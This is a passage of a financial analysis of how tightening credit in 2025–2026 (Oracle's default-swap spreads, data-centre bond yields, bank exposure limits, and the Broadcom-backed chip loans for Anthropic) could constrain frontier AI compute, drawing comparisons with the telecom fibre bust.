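In the late 1990s, investors funded several national fibre-optic networks at once. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the boom to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that the total length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Many builders believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, a sixteen-fold increase each year. Odlyzko calls this belief one of the boom's most destructive myths.

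The telecom bust began in 2000. Investors who had paid for growth stopped funding companies that spent more cash than they took in, according to one participant in a panel reported by Knowledge at Wharton. By 2002 there had been more than 60 bankruptcies in the sector, and companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade, according to Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*. In 2011, installations in the United States reached their highest level since 2000.

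Customers kept their service. Global Crossing, which ran one of the largest networks, went bankrupt in January 2002 and received an offer of $750 million, which an analyst told the Los Angeles Times (2002) was worth 7 or 8 cents on the dollar. The network kept operating, and by 2011 it was by most measures the third-largest part of the global internet. Level 3, a larger network company, agreed to buy it that year for $3 billion, according to Fortune (2011). By then, dozens of companies could carry data between American cities, and they competed so hard that an extra unit of traffic cost almost nothing.

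A similar collapse in AI could leave frontier developers with cheaper compute. Whoever bought a bankrupt neocloud's chips for a tenth of their original price could rent them out for much less and still make a profit. But much of the fibre laid during the boom was still unused more than a decade later, and chips left idle for that long would be worth almost nothing by the time demand caught up.

Frontier developers also depend much more on new construction than internet users did. The telecoms companies had built far ahead of demand, so traffic could grow for years on the existing cables. If every AI data centre stayed open under new owners but nobody built another for three years, developers could keep serving customers and train more models of the present size. They would struggle to train one that needed ten times as much compute, unless they took capacity from customers or found much more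 efficient methods.

### How far AI met the conditions by late 2026

Pressure worked best where borrowers had few other sources of money, no rich company wanted to take over their projects, and returns had already been poor. In late 2026, the first condition was partly true of AI and the second was barely true. Returns varied widely from company to company.

Coal companies lost banks that had supplied most of their debt, whereas AI builders were gaining new lenders. Private credit was playing a rapidly growing role, according to BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026). But it still depends partly on banks, which help fund the vehicles that channel it into data centres, as BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* notes. A credit fund could easily replace a bank that stopped lending to builders, but if banks also stopped lending to the funds, builders could lose both sources at once.

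Coal plants attracted few outside buyers. One study that Green and Vallee cite found that private, institutional and foreign owners held only 11 percent of American coal-fired capacity. In AI, several companies were rich enough to take over a failed builder's sites. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a major difference from the telecoms boom is that profitable companies with large cash flows are doing much of the investing, whereas heavily indebted newcomers built many of the fibre networks.

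Hyperscalers' cash has limits too. Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS expected the five largest to spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026, and that this spending was outpacing their earnings. A takeover could also slow one developer while helping another. If Alphabet bought a neocloud that supplied Anthropic, it could keep renting out the chips or use them to train Google's models.

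Returns had been poor in all three older industries. The median coal company in Green and Vallee's sample earned 1.9 percent on its assets. In AI, some neoclouds were struggling to borrow, but customers were paying for AI services and shareholders still expected large profits. In January 2026 the BIS observed that share prices were far higher than debt markets implied. Shareholders could therefore keep encouraging a company to build while its lenders grew more careful.

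Poor returns may matter more than the other two conditions. In telecoms, companies such as Verizon had billions of dollars to spend, but the Wharton panel expected them to buy troubled rivals and the assets of bankrupt ones. They had little reason to keep laying cable on the same scale when used networks were so cheap. If AI revenue fell far short of expectations, hyperscalers could also buy existing assets instead of building, and their shareholders might start asking for cash as shale investors did. Private credit funds would have less reason to replace a cautious bank, because they too would doubt that the next data centre could repay its loan.

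## Borrowing costs and refused loans in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, lenders were still eager to finance AI. When Meta sold bonds, investors sought four times as many as it offered. Two weeks later, Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* reported that a 30-year Oracle bond had lost about 8 percent of its value since its October peak. Oracle is a software company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, and investors came to treat its debt as a gauge of the risk in AI lending.

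Oracle's credit default swaps drew particular attention. These contracts work like insurance: the buyer pays a yearly premium and receives a payout if the borrower defaults. In November 2025 the premium was 80 basis points, or $0.80 a year for every $100 of Oracle's debt. By July 2026 it had reached about 198, according to 赵, in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. The rating agency S&P had just cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, which is debt with a substantial risk of default. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* gave a record of 288 in mid-October. On 4 December the premium hit another record of about 385, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed an internal revenue target by nearly 20 percent, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*.

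If lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default, a credit default swap premium of 80 basis points implies about a 1.3 percent chance of default each year, and a premium of 385 basis points implies about 6.4 percent. The actual chances are probably lower, because sellers of swaps also charge for bearing risk.

Oracle pays nothing for these swaps, which outsiders trade with one another, and the interest on its existing bonds is fixed. The change would affect Oracle when it borrowed again. On 4 December its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 8.5 percent, which is the yearly return to someone who bought at that day's price. Buyers of a new Oracle bond would want a similar return. But Oracle had said in November that it had already raised all the money its OpenAI contract required. Morgan Stanley was sceptical, according to *Oracle Anleihen*, a German market summary, and pointed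 to Oracle's rising lease obligations and its use of credit from suppliers.

### How far yields rose, and how much of the rise was about AI

At the start of 2026, the highest-rated asset-backed data-centre bonds, which pay investors out of the rent from particular buildings, yielded less than 5 percent. By October similar bonds yielded close to 7 percent, the Morgan Stanley strategist Carolyn Campbell said in a podcast quoted in Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. Borrowers with weaker credit paid far more, and Bloomberg counted at least 18 data-centre financings with yields of 10 percent or higher.

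Some of this increase had nothing to do with AI, because government bond yields had also risen. Ten-year US Treasuries paid about 5.1 percent in early December, according to *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026). The spread on five-year data-centre bonds with a single-A rating averaged 2.57 percentage points in the three months to early November, up from 1.95 in the first quarter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. If yields on these bonds rose by 2 points, as they did on Campbell's, the increase of about 0.6 points in the spread accounts for only about a third of the rise.

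The two causes may be partly connected. The Bank of England suggested in November 2026 that heavy borrowing by AI companies might be helping to push up real interest rates around the world, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If so, AI companies are also raising borrowing costs for governments and home buyers.

Wider spreads added little to the hyperscalers' costs. Korea JoongAng Daily cites Bank of America figures showing that spreads on their ten-year bonds widened by about 0.5 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.2 for high-quality industrial companies unrelated to AI. If the hyperscalers had paid the extra 0.3 points on all of the roughly $300 billion of bonds they sold in 2026, it would have cost them about $900 million a year, which is very little compared with the more than $1 trillion they are expected to spend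 on AI in two years.

A Reuters analysis of 110 bonds shows how differently investors treated other borrowers (CNA, *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, 2 December). The figures for Oracle, CoreWeave and groups of companies are medians.

| Borrower | Increase in spread over three months, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
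| Black Pearl Compute, with Amazon as tenant | 61 |
| Data-centre projects overall | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, with CoreWeave as tenant | 290 |
| CoreWeave's bonds without collateral | 557 |

Black Pearl and Galaxy both own data centres and lease them out. Investors raised borrowing costs much more for the one whose rental income depends on a heavily indebted neocloud. The two sites may differ in other ways, but the comparison fits what lenders had long said, that the tenant matters to them.

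### What a higher rate adds to the cost of compute

If a company borrows an amount *P* at interest rate *r* and repays it in *n* equal yearly instalments, each instalment is

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

Chips age quickly, so lenders want loans for them repaid in about five years. They can wait much longer for repayment of a loan for a building. The table shows the yearly instalment on $10 billion borrowed for each.

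| Interest rate | Chips, over 5 years | Buildings, over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $2.31 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 7 percent | $2.44 billion (5.6 percent more) | $1.10 billion (14 percent more) |
| 11 percent | $2.71 billion (17 percent more) | $1.39 billion (44 percent more) |

Interest matters less for chips because the borrower must repay the $10 billion so soon. Even without interest, repayments would be $2 billion a year.

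The computing equipment for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs $5.6 billion, and the building and its power connections cost $2.6 billion. If the owner borrowed the whole amount on these terms, a rise in the interest rate from 5 to 7 percent would increase yearly repayments by about 7 percent, from $1.54 billion to $1.65 billion. The cost of the compute would rise by a smaller percentage, because the rent also covers electricity and staff.

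A frontier developer that expects large profits from its next model is unlikely to abandon that model because compute costs 7 percent more. It could make up the difference by using its chips a little more efficiently. It also has few alternatives to paying the higher price. CoreWeave said in November that it had about ten times as much demand as available capacity, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges*.

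Higher borrowing costs may hurt the owner of the campus much more. Bloomberg notes that data-centre owners often lock in their rent under long leases. Suppose the owner has agreed a rent that leaves $1.70 billion a year after running costs, but has yet to arrange the loan. It would make about $160 million a year at 5 percent interest and $50 million at 7 percent. At 9 percent it would lose $60 million a year, and would have to renegotiate the rent or abandon the project.

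Higher rates alone can stop a builder with thin margins and a fixed rent, and can make marginal sites not worth starting. But the rates that the strongest borrowers were paying in late 2026 could not plausibly have made a frontier developer shrink or postpone a model it expected to sell well. Lenders would have to withhold money to have a larger effect.

### How banks run out of room

Banks limit how much they will lend to one company or industry, even when each loan looks good. By spring 2026 several had reached those limits with Oracle. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes a $38 billion package of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle would rent. JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to pass much of it on to other lenders, as they had planned. Many of the usual buyers had their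 own limits on exposure to a single company, according to Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*.

How quickly a bank can sell its loans affects its lending as much as the size of its limit does. Suppose a bank will hold at most $10 billion of data-centre loans at a time and sells every loan it makes. It can lend $60 billion a year if each sale takes two months, but only $24 billion if each takes five. That is a 60 percent drop in new lending, even though the bank has not lowered its limit or changed its view of any borrower. A lending executive at a large European bank told Bloomberg that selling the debt or transferring its risk could take five months.

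A bank could sell its loans faster by accepting a lower price, but it would then have to record a loss. Some banks did this to free up money for new loans, while others kept the old loans and made fewer new ones, according to Sky TG24, an Italian broadcaster summarising the Wall Street Journal.

Banks can also keep a loan and pay someone else to bear part of the risk. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a bank typically transfers 20 to 50 percent of a loan's risk to insurers and pays them 50 to 70 percent of what it expects to earn on that part. For example, a bank might expect to earn $25 million a year on a $1 billion loan. If it insures $400 million, it pays the insurers $5 million to $7 million of the $10 million it expected to earn on that part. In exchange, it has room to lend another $400 million.

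A bank that has reached its limit can keep lending by buying this cover, as long as enough insurers will sell it. Korea JoongAng Daily counted over 70 insurers selling such cover on project loans in late 2026, up from only a few ten years earlier. But some insurers had told the broker Willis Towers Watson months earlier that they were at or near their own limits for data centres, according to Bloomberg.

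Higher interest rates do not always bring in new lenders, because an investor who expects the next deal to pay more has good reason to wait, even if today's rate looks attractive. A five-year bond that pays 7 percent loses about 4 percent of its value if similar new bonds start paying 8 percent, which wipes out more than half of one year's interest. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management told Bloomberg that banks and borrowers were openly willing to let earlier buyers take such losses.

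These limits changed who leased one data centre expansion. Lenders balked at financing the developer Crusoe's expansion of a site in Abilene, Texas, with Oracle as tenant, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Hindustan Times. Crusoe leased the expansion to Microsoft, a richer company, instead. This may have left OpenAI, Oracle's main AI customer, with less compute than it wanted. Lenders became less worried about Oracle after it promised to cover its 2026 funding needs by raising about $50 billion from shares and bonds.

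### Tenants who can leave

A lease reassures a lender only if the customer has to keep paying. One hedge fund told Bloomberg that it rejected a data-centre deal because the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Partners at a large law firm had seen contracts that let customers leave after a delay of 180 days. Customers have good reason to want such a clause, since they may need the compute for a particular training run or product. But large projects often run late, so the customer could leave just when the builder is short of money.

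Oracle added to this worry in September 2026. It had agreed to rent Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that could cost as much as $165 billion, from a unit of Blue Owl, Meta's partner in Hyperion. The gas pipeline for the campus's power plant fell about six months behind after a state office denied permits. Oracle then sent the developer a notice invoking force majeure, a clause that lets one side pause its obligations because of problems outside its control. According to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026), Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the site missed its 2028 opening date, and was not trying to leave the lease. Blue Owl said the notice did not change anyone's financial commitments. Oracle said it was not pulling out and that the two sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive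 New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

Banks had already lent the project $18 billion, which at 7 percent interest costs $105 million a month whether or not the site is open. The trouble began with a permit and a pipeline, but it made lenders more nervous about other data centres, even those without such problems. In another case, CNA reports that S&P lowered its rating on Edged Compute's bonds after a power transmission delay pushed the opening of the company's Chicago site into 2028.

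### What lenders told reporters

For its October article, Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, money managers and others involved in data-centre financing. All of them said raising money was significantly harder than a few months earlier.

The article's strongest evidence of refusals comes from unnamed sources, including the hedge fund, the European bank executive and a person who said that the investment firm KKR was avoiding data centres in remote places. Named sources mostly described caution or higher prices. Armen Panossian, who jointly runs the investment firm Oaktree, said it had become very careful about the quality of the assets behind these deals. An important exception is Michael Arougheti, the head of the large private credit firm Ares. He said on an earnings call that Ares would not take part in loans for chips because he did not know how to judge how quickly the technology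 would lose value, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026).

Reuters reported on 9 November that banks and other credit investors were examining AI debt more closely. Korea JoongAng Daily repeats Reuters' quotation from Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, who said that debt investors' "books have become full" after a year of unrestrained lending. Poggi sees many deals, but as a lawyer he doesn't decide which loans banks make.

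There is little reason to doubt that credit tightened, even though lenders gain when borrowers think money is scarce and accept worse terms. The interviews are consistent with the yields and with the banks' trouble selling loans. They are much weaker evidence of how many data centres went without funding, because a lender who turns down a deal may not know whether someone else funded it.

A bank that sells data-centre loans may be leaving the business, but it may also be making room for new lending. In November the Dutch bank ING was trying to sell about $500 million of these loans, including $25 million connected to Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment group SoftBank. Citi and JPMorgan were exploring similar sales either to reduce their risk or to make room for new lending, according to newmoney's *AI*, a Greek summary of press reports.

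### Which builders had trouble

Several neoclouds had difficulty borrowing that autumn. Nebius replaced a failed bond sale with a secured loan. Volta Infrastructure Holdings got its $5 billion loan, but JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer lenders a bigger discount and more interest, which raised the yield above 11 percent.

Nscale and Firmus had trouble selling shares. Nscale had hoped to list on the stock market in December, but Sky TG24 reported in early November that this was no longer likely. Firmus and two other infrastructure companies, SB Energy and AirTrunk, postponed their listings, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt* (2026). A failed share sale can also reduce borrowing, because lenders expect shareholders to put in money too. If lenders will cover 80 percent of a project's cost, a builder that fails to raise $1 billion from shareholders also can't borrow the accompanying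 $4 billion.

Tighter financing directly affected at least one frontier developer. Sky TG24 reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion amid a fall in technology shares. The smaller target may have affected its plans for later years, but $20 billion would still be a very large amount of new funding.

CoreWeave shows how a neocloud could keep building while paying more to borrow. Its net interest expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $846 million, about four times its operating income (CoreWeave, 2026). By early December, its unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5 percent. On a $10 billion loan repaid in equal annual payments over five years, a company would pay about 37 percent more each year at that rate than at 5 percent.

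CoreWeave said it would not borrow on those terms. It expected its next loan to use Nvidia chips as collateral, cost 7 to 7.5 percent and cover more than 90 percent of equipment spending. It also expected $9 billion in customer deposits and advance payments within three months. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) reports that on 10 November, during the bond sell-off, the company raised the lower end of its planned spending for the year from $35 billion to $37 billion. The power supply of its working data centres had doubled since January.

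CoreWeave planned to spend more even after its bonds had collapsed, although it had a strong incentive to reassure investors, and construction in 2026 relied partly on money it had raised earlier. Lenders wouldn't lend at a tolerable rate on its general promise to repay, but they would lend against chips and signed contracts. This pattern fits Stiglitz and Weiss's theory of credit rationing better than it fits a general refusal to fund AI.

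### Who could still borrow

The hyperscalers kept borrowing heavily, selling $296 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-November, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Korea JoongAng Daily. Goldman had expected $250 billion for the whole year, and raised its forecast for 2027 from $420 billion to $440 billion. On 1 December, Amazon announced a plan to raise another $13 billion from bonds that investors can convert into shares.

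Even risky borrowers raised far more in 2026 than in 2025. Data-centre builders and neoclouds had sold about $37 billion of junk bonds by the start of December 2026, compared with $8.6 billion in all of 2025, according to *KI-Schulden am Anleihemarkt*. But that total counts all sales since January, so sales could have fallen sharply in the last few months.

US sales of bonds that pay investors from data-centre rents or mortgages were 1.2 percent higher in the year to 6 November than in the same period of 2025, but 19.9 percent lower over the latest three months. This drop is better evidence of reduced lending than any interview, but the market is small. Borrowers raised about $22 billion from it in that period, while all AI-related borrowers had raised more than $500 billion by early December, according to a Reuters count of LSEG data. Some borrowers who did not sell these bonds may have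 found money elsewhere.

Lenders also continued to make very large loans. In early November, Infobae described a planned $40 billion financing package to buy chips for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, as the next test of how much AI risk investors would accept. Later that month, SpaceX completed a $32 billion debt deal to fund access to chips, according to Business Standard. The two figures may not cover the same financing, so the gap does not show that lenders cut the loan. Anthropic obtained large chip loans that autumn too.

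*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) suggests that credit may determine the pace of AI. Brill works at the investment firm Invesco, managing investments in the bonds of companies with strong credit ratings. The claim is plausible for a neocloud that has electricity and customers but no loan. It is harder to defend for the hyperscalers whose bonds investors like Brill buy, because those companies raised more money in 2026 than ever, at only slightly wider spreads.

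The hyperscalers could later face a stricter limit on borrowing. Many weaker builders can borrow only because a chipmaker or hyperscaler backs them with a guarantee. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, warned in Bloomberg's article that lenders might reach their exposure limits for the few companies giving these guarantees. If every loan depended on Nvidia, Amazon or Google, a bank at its limit for those three could refuse a sound project even with a generous guarantee. Oracle's case had already shown how this could happen, though its credit rating was much weaker.

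### What central banks did

In its first detailed warning, in December 2025, the Bank of England said that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, by some industry estimates, and that outside financiers would supply about half, mostly as debt. At the time, it still considered credit spreads narrow by historical standards.

The Bank of England's concern grew over the following year. In July 2026 it said that weaknesses in credit markets, including private credit, had persisted and in some cases worsened, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). It also modelled a shock in which American shares fell by 45 percent, spreads on corporate bonds widened by 3.5 percentage points and the dollar kept losing value, and estimated that Britain's GDP would fall by about 2.2 percent as a result. In September, its financial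 policy committee cited JP Morgan's estimate that companies would borrow about $4.1 trillion to pay for AI between 2026 and 2030, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*.

In November the Bank of England put the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it measures what the companies could have to pay, not actual losses. The Bank also reported that some private credit funds had become more selective about AI deals and that trouble at one company could affect financing for similar projects. But it found that the effects on other markets had so far been limited.

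The Bank of England made lending easier while it was warning about AI debt, so its warnings do not necessarily mean it was trying to slow AI. It wants lenders to survive if the loans go bad. In December 2025 it announced the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. The cut was meant to encourage lending and economic growth, as BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported. In November 2026 the Bank announced changes that would cut the requirements by another 30 basis points and free up about £100 billion of lending.

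Capital requirements set how much of a bank's lending must come from its shareholders' money instead of borrowed money. If the requirement falls from 10 percent to 9.7 percent, £10 of shareholders' money can support about £103 of loans instead of £100. Banks could lend the extra money to home buyers or shops as easily as to data centres, and a looser rule does not oblige a bank to raise its own limit on loans connected to Oracle. The Bank of England had also raised interest rates in October, for the first time in more than three years, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, and higher rates make borrowing more expensive for everyone.

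Japan's financial regulator increased its supervision of loans for AI data centres, according to SGGP. China's central bank instead encouraged banks to lend more to AI, software and service companies with few assets to offer as collateral. Banks are usually reluctant to lend to such companies, so the policy could help Chinese developers a great deal if banks followed it. SGGP does not report how much they lent.

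## Two loans that bought chips for Anthropic

In June and October 2026, lenders agreed to lend almost $100 billion for chips that Anthropic would use. In each case a new company borrowed the money, rather than Anthropic itself, and the chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of what the lenders could lose. Credit for AI tightened between the two deals, so they offer a before-and-after comparison for one frontier developer.

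### How a lease becomes a loan

The chips are tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google designs together with Broadcom. They come in racks with their networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research group, describes how the June deal works:

1. Anthropic signs a lease and promises to pay rent on the racks for five years.
2. A special-purpose vehicle borrows money on the strength of that promise.
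3. The vehicle buys the racks, owns them, and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Senior lenders take the sale proceeds first, and Broadcom makes up their shortfall, to an agreed limit. Junior lenders get whatever is left.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, so that the amount they have lent stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize. Broadcom's possible liability rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent.

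Anthropic gets to use about $35 billion of equipment without having to provide the money itself, and Broadcom gets a very large order. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the company was helping two AI labs to "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and their upfront costs, according to SiliconANGLE.

Lenders paid for the buildings that house the racks in a similar way. Anthropic rents space from Fluidstack, which leases five data centres from separate project companies. Those companies borrowed about $15.2 billion, and Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stopped paying. Even with that promise, the debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner, pays a fairly high interest rate of 7.75 percent, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

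### The June loan

Apollo, the investment firm that led the deal, announced it on 9 June together with Broadcom and Blackstone (Apollo, 2026). They described it as the first transaction on a platform that would finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute by 2028 for frontier developers, including OpenAI. The announcement left out Broadcom's guarantee, which Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report, with a maximum liability of $29 billion.

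| Layer of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |

Early reports put the loan at $36 billion, with $31 billion guaranteed and $4.6 billion unguaranteed. The final total was $34.5 billion, which most later reports round to $35 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is slightly lower than the $30 billion of debt it backs, probably because Anthropic will pay some rent on the first racks before the last ones arrive.

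Lenders considering the unguaranteed notes wanted a detailed look at Anthropic's finances, but Anthropic resisted, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Some lenders turned the deal down as a result. Borrowers normally provide this information, and it mattered more here because these lenders would have no claim on Broadcom. Anthropic had just filed its share-sale documents confidentially and expected to complete the loan before the public could read them.

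The lenders who left could not judge the borrower, so they withdrew instead of asking for more interest, much as Stiglitz and Weiss's theory predicts. But other investors replaced them. The notes paid 8.5 percent, a little less than the 8.75 to 9 percent discussed earlier, according to Semafor's *Liz's view*. Anthropic kept its accounts private and still got the money, which suggests that the lenders had little leverage over it in June. Their demands were also purely financial, and Semafor does not report any lender asking about the safety of Anthropic's models.

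### The October loan

In August, Broadcom was discussing $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt for the next loan, according to The Standard's *Broadcom in talks to raise more than US60 bln in debt*. By October the plan had shrunk to about $60 billion, enough for roughly 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs.

Broadcom spent almost two months asking banks to commit more than $40 billion. Interest rates were rising, AI companies were having a turbulent autumn, and some banks considered pulling out, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called banks over the final weekend and agreed to higher interest rates and wider guarantees. The companies announced a $63 billion deal on Monday 26 October. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged the senior loan, and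 Blackstone provided part of the junior, or second-lien, debt.

Tan said the deal "validates that there is capital available", according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*. Capital was available, but the banks required Broadcom to pay more and promise more before they would provide it.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
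| Compute | More than 1 gigawatt | About 1.5 gigawatts |
| Senior debt backed by Broadcom | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt without backing | $4.5 billion | About $18 billion |
| Interest on the junior debt | 8.5 percent | 10 percent on Blackstone's half, plus fees |
| Broadcom's maximum liability | $29 billion | About $43 billion |

Several similar figures in the October reports refer to different things. Shortly before the announcement, the plan was for $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. Two people then told Reuters that the final senior loan was about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the $63 billion total, according to The Standard's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up US$63 billion*. The remaining $19.5 billion is slightly more than the junior debt in later reports, and the companies did not publish a breakdown. A separate agreement from March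 lets Anthropic borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom by issuing notes that Broadcom can convert into shares. This money would help pay Anthropic's rent and is not part of the $63 billion.

Lenders had committed to the October deal, but the vehicle will not draw the money until 2027, when deliveries are due to begin. Blackstone had committed to $9 billion of the junior debt, and the arrangers expected to offer the rest to other investors over the following months, according to Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*.

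The banks also have to find buyers for about $22 billion of the senior debt, which they plan to sell as investment-grade bonds only after the chips arrive, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek press summary. They have promised to cap the interest rate the borrower pays. If investors then want one percentage point more than the cap, and the borrower repays the debt in equal yearly instalments over five years, the banks would lose roughly $600 million by selling it.

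They had reason to worry about selling it. Apollo had not yet sold all the debt from its own Anthropic deal, according to Sky TG24. Morgan Stanley was also struggling to sell a bond of only about $300 million for a data centre used by the neocloud Lambda, even after raising the yield considerably.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

In the October deal, Broadcom has to pay if the racks sell for less than 72.5 percent of what Anthropic still owes on the lease. Observer gives an example in which Anthropic owes $100 and the racks fetch $60, so Broadcom pays $12.50. The table extends this example by assuming that the vehicle also owes its lenders $100, of which $72.50 is senior debt, close to the real proportion.

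| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders receive | Junior lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | Nothing | $72.50 | $17.50 |
| $60 | $12.50 | $72.50 | Nothing |
| $20 | $52.50 | $72.50 | Nothing |

Senior lenders get their money back in all three cases, as long as Broadcom can pay, so they can lend without assessing Anthropic closely. Junior lenders have Anthropic's guarantee of the rent its subsidiaries owe, but after a default they may depend almost entirely on the price of used chips.

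Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, thinks lenders underestimate that price. When an analyst asked how much more AI debt Blackstone's insurance clients could take, Gray brought up Spirit Airlines, whose planes were finding new operators after it stopped flying in May. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA is more doubtful about these chips. TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else because fewer customers are set up to use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises Fortune.

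The airline comparison also has a weakness in timing. One airline can fail while others are short of planes. Anthropic might likewise fail because a rival had overtaken it, and the rival might then want the chips. But it might also fail in a general slump in demand for AI, when used chips would be cheapest.

### What lenders charged for relying on Anthropic

The June loan is unusually good evidence of what lenders thought of Anthropic, because the same vehicle borrowed against the same rent and racks both with and without a guarantee. The guaranteed A2 debt paid 5.75 percent and the unguaranteed debt paid 8.5 percent. Epoch AI treats this gap of 2.75 percentage points as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 lenders also get paid first.

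The break-even formula for a one-year loan gives a rough estimate of the default risk that would justify the gap, using 5.75 percent as the safe rate. If lenders expected to recover nothing after a default, they would need 8.5 percent to cover a default risk of about 2.5 percent a year. If they expected to recover 40 percent, the same rate would cover a risk of about 4 percent a year. Lenders' actual estimates of default risk were probably lower, because they would also want to be paid for bearing risk and for holding notes that are hard to resell.

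Epoch AI's upper bound applies to the price of $4.5 billion of debt. Without Broadcom's backstop, Anthropic would have had to find another $30 billion from lenders relying on its credit alone, who might have wanted far more than 8.5 percent or refused to lend. So the backstop may have been worth more to Anthropic than the gap suggests, mainly because it brought in lenders who would not otherwise have lent.

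If enough lenders had been willing to provide the whole loan at 8.5 percent, the extra cost would have been bearable. Assuming the A1 debt carried about 5 percent interest and the vehicle repaid everything in five equal yearly instalments, its payments would have risen 7 percent, from about $8.2 billion to $8.8 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion in May.

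Blackstone's October loan carried a 10 percent interest rate, plus fees and an issue discount. Borrowers with similar credit ratings were paying about 7 percent in the public bond market, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acepta pagar intereses del 10% a Blackstone* (2026). KBRA had rated Anthropic one notch below investment grade in June.

The rate rose even though the October junior lenders were better protected in one respect. They would start to recover money once the racks fetched more than about 70 percent of the total debt, compared with about 87 percent in June. Market rates had risen and the vehicle needed four times as much junior debt, so the increase does not necessarily mean that lenders had become more worried about Anthropic. Blackstone also owned shares in Anthropic before it made the loan, so its decision is weaker evidence of what an outside lender would do.

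It's also unclear who pays the higher rate. According to press reports, Anthropic offered Blackstone 10 percent. But Observer notes that the October deal transferred part of an existing obligation and left Anthropic's rent unchanged, and it was Tan who agreed to the banks' higher rates. Broadcom may therefore have absorbed some of the cost. Either way, the amount is modest, since an extra 1.5 points on $18 billion adds about $180 million a year to repayments over five years.

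In September a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed to lend to Anthropic directly through a $15 billion credit line, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If Anthropic earns investment-grade ratings, it will pay between 0.75 and 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Until then, the banks also have guarantees and claims on collateral. Banks sometimes offer such lines cheaply to win other business from a company, so this rate is weaker evidence of their opinion of Anthropic than the rate on the June notes.

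### Meta could give its own guarantee

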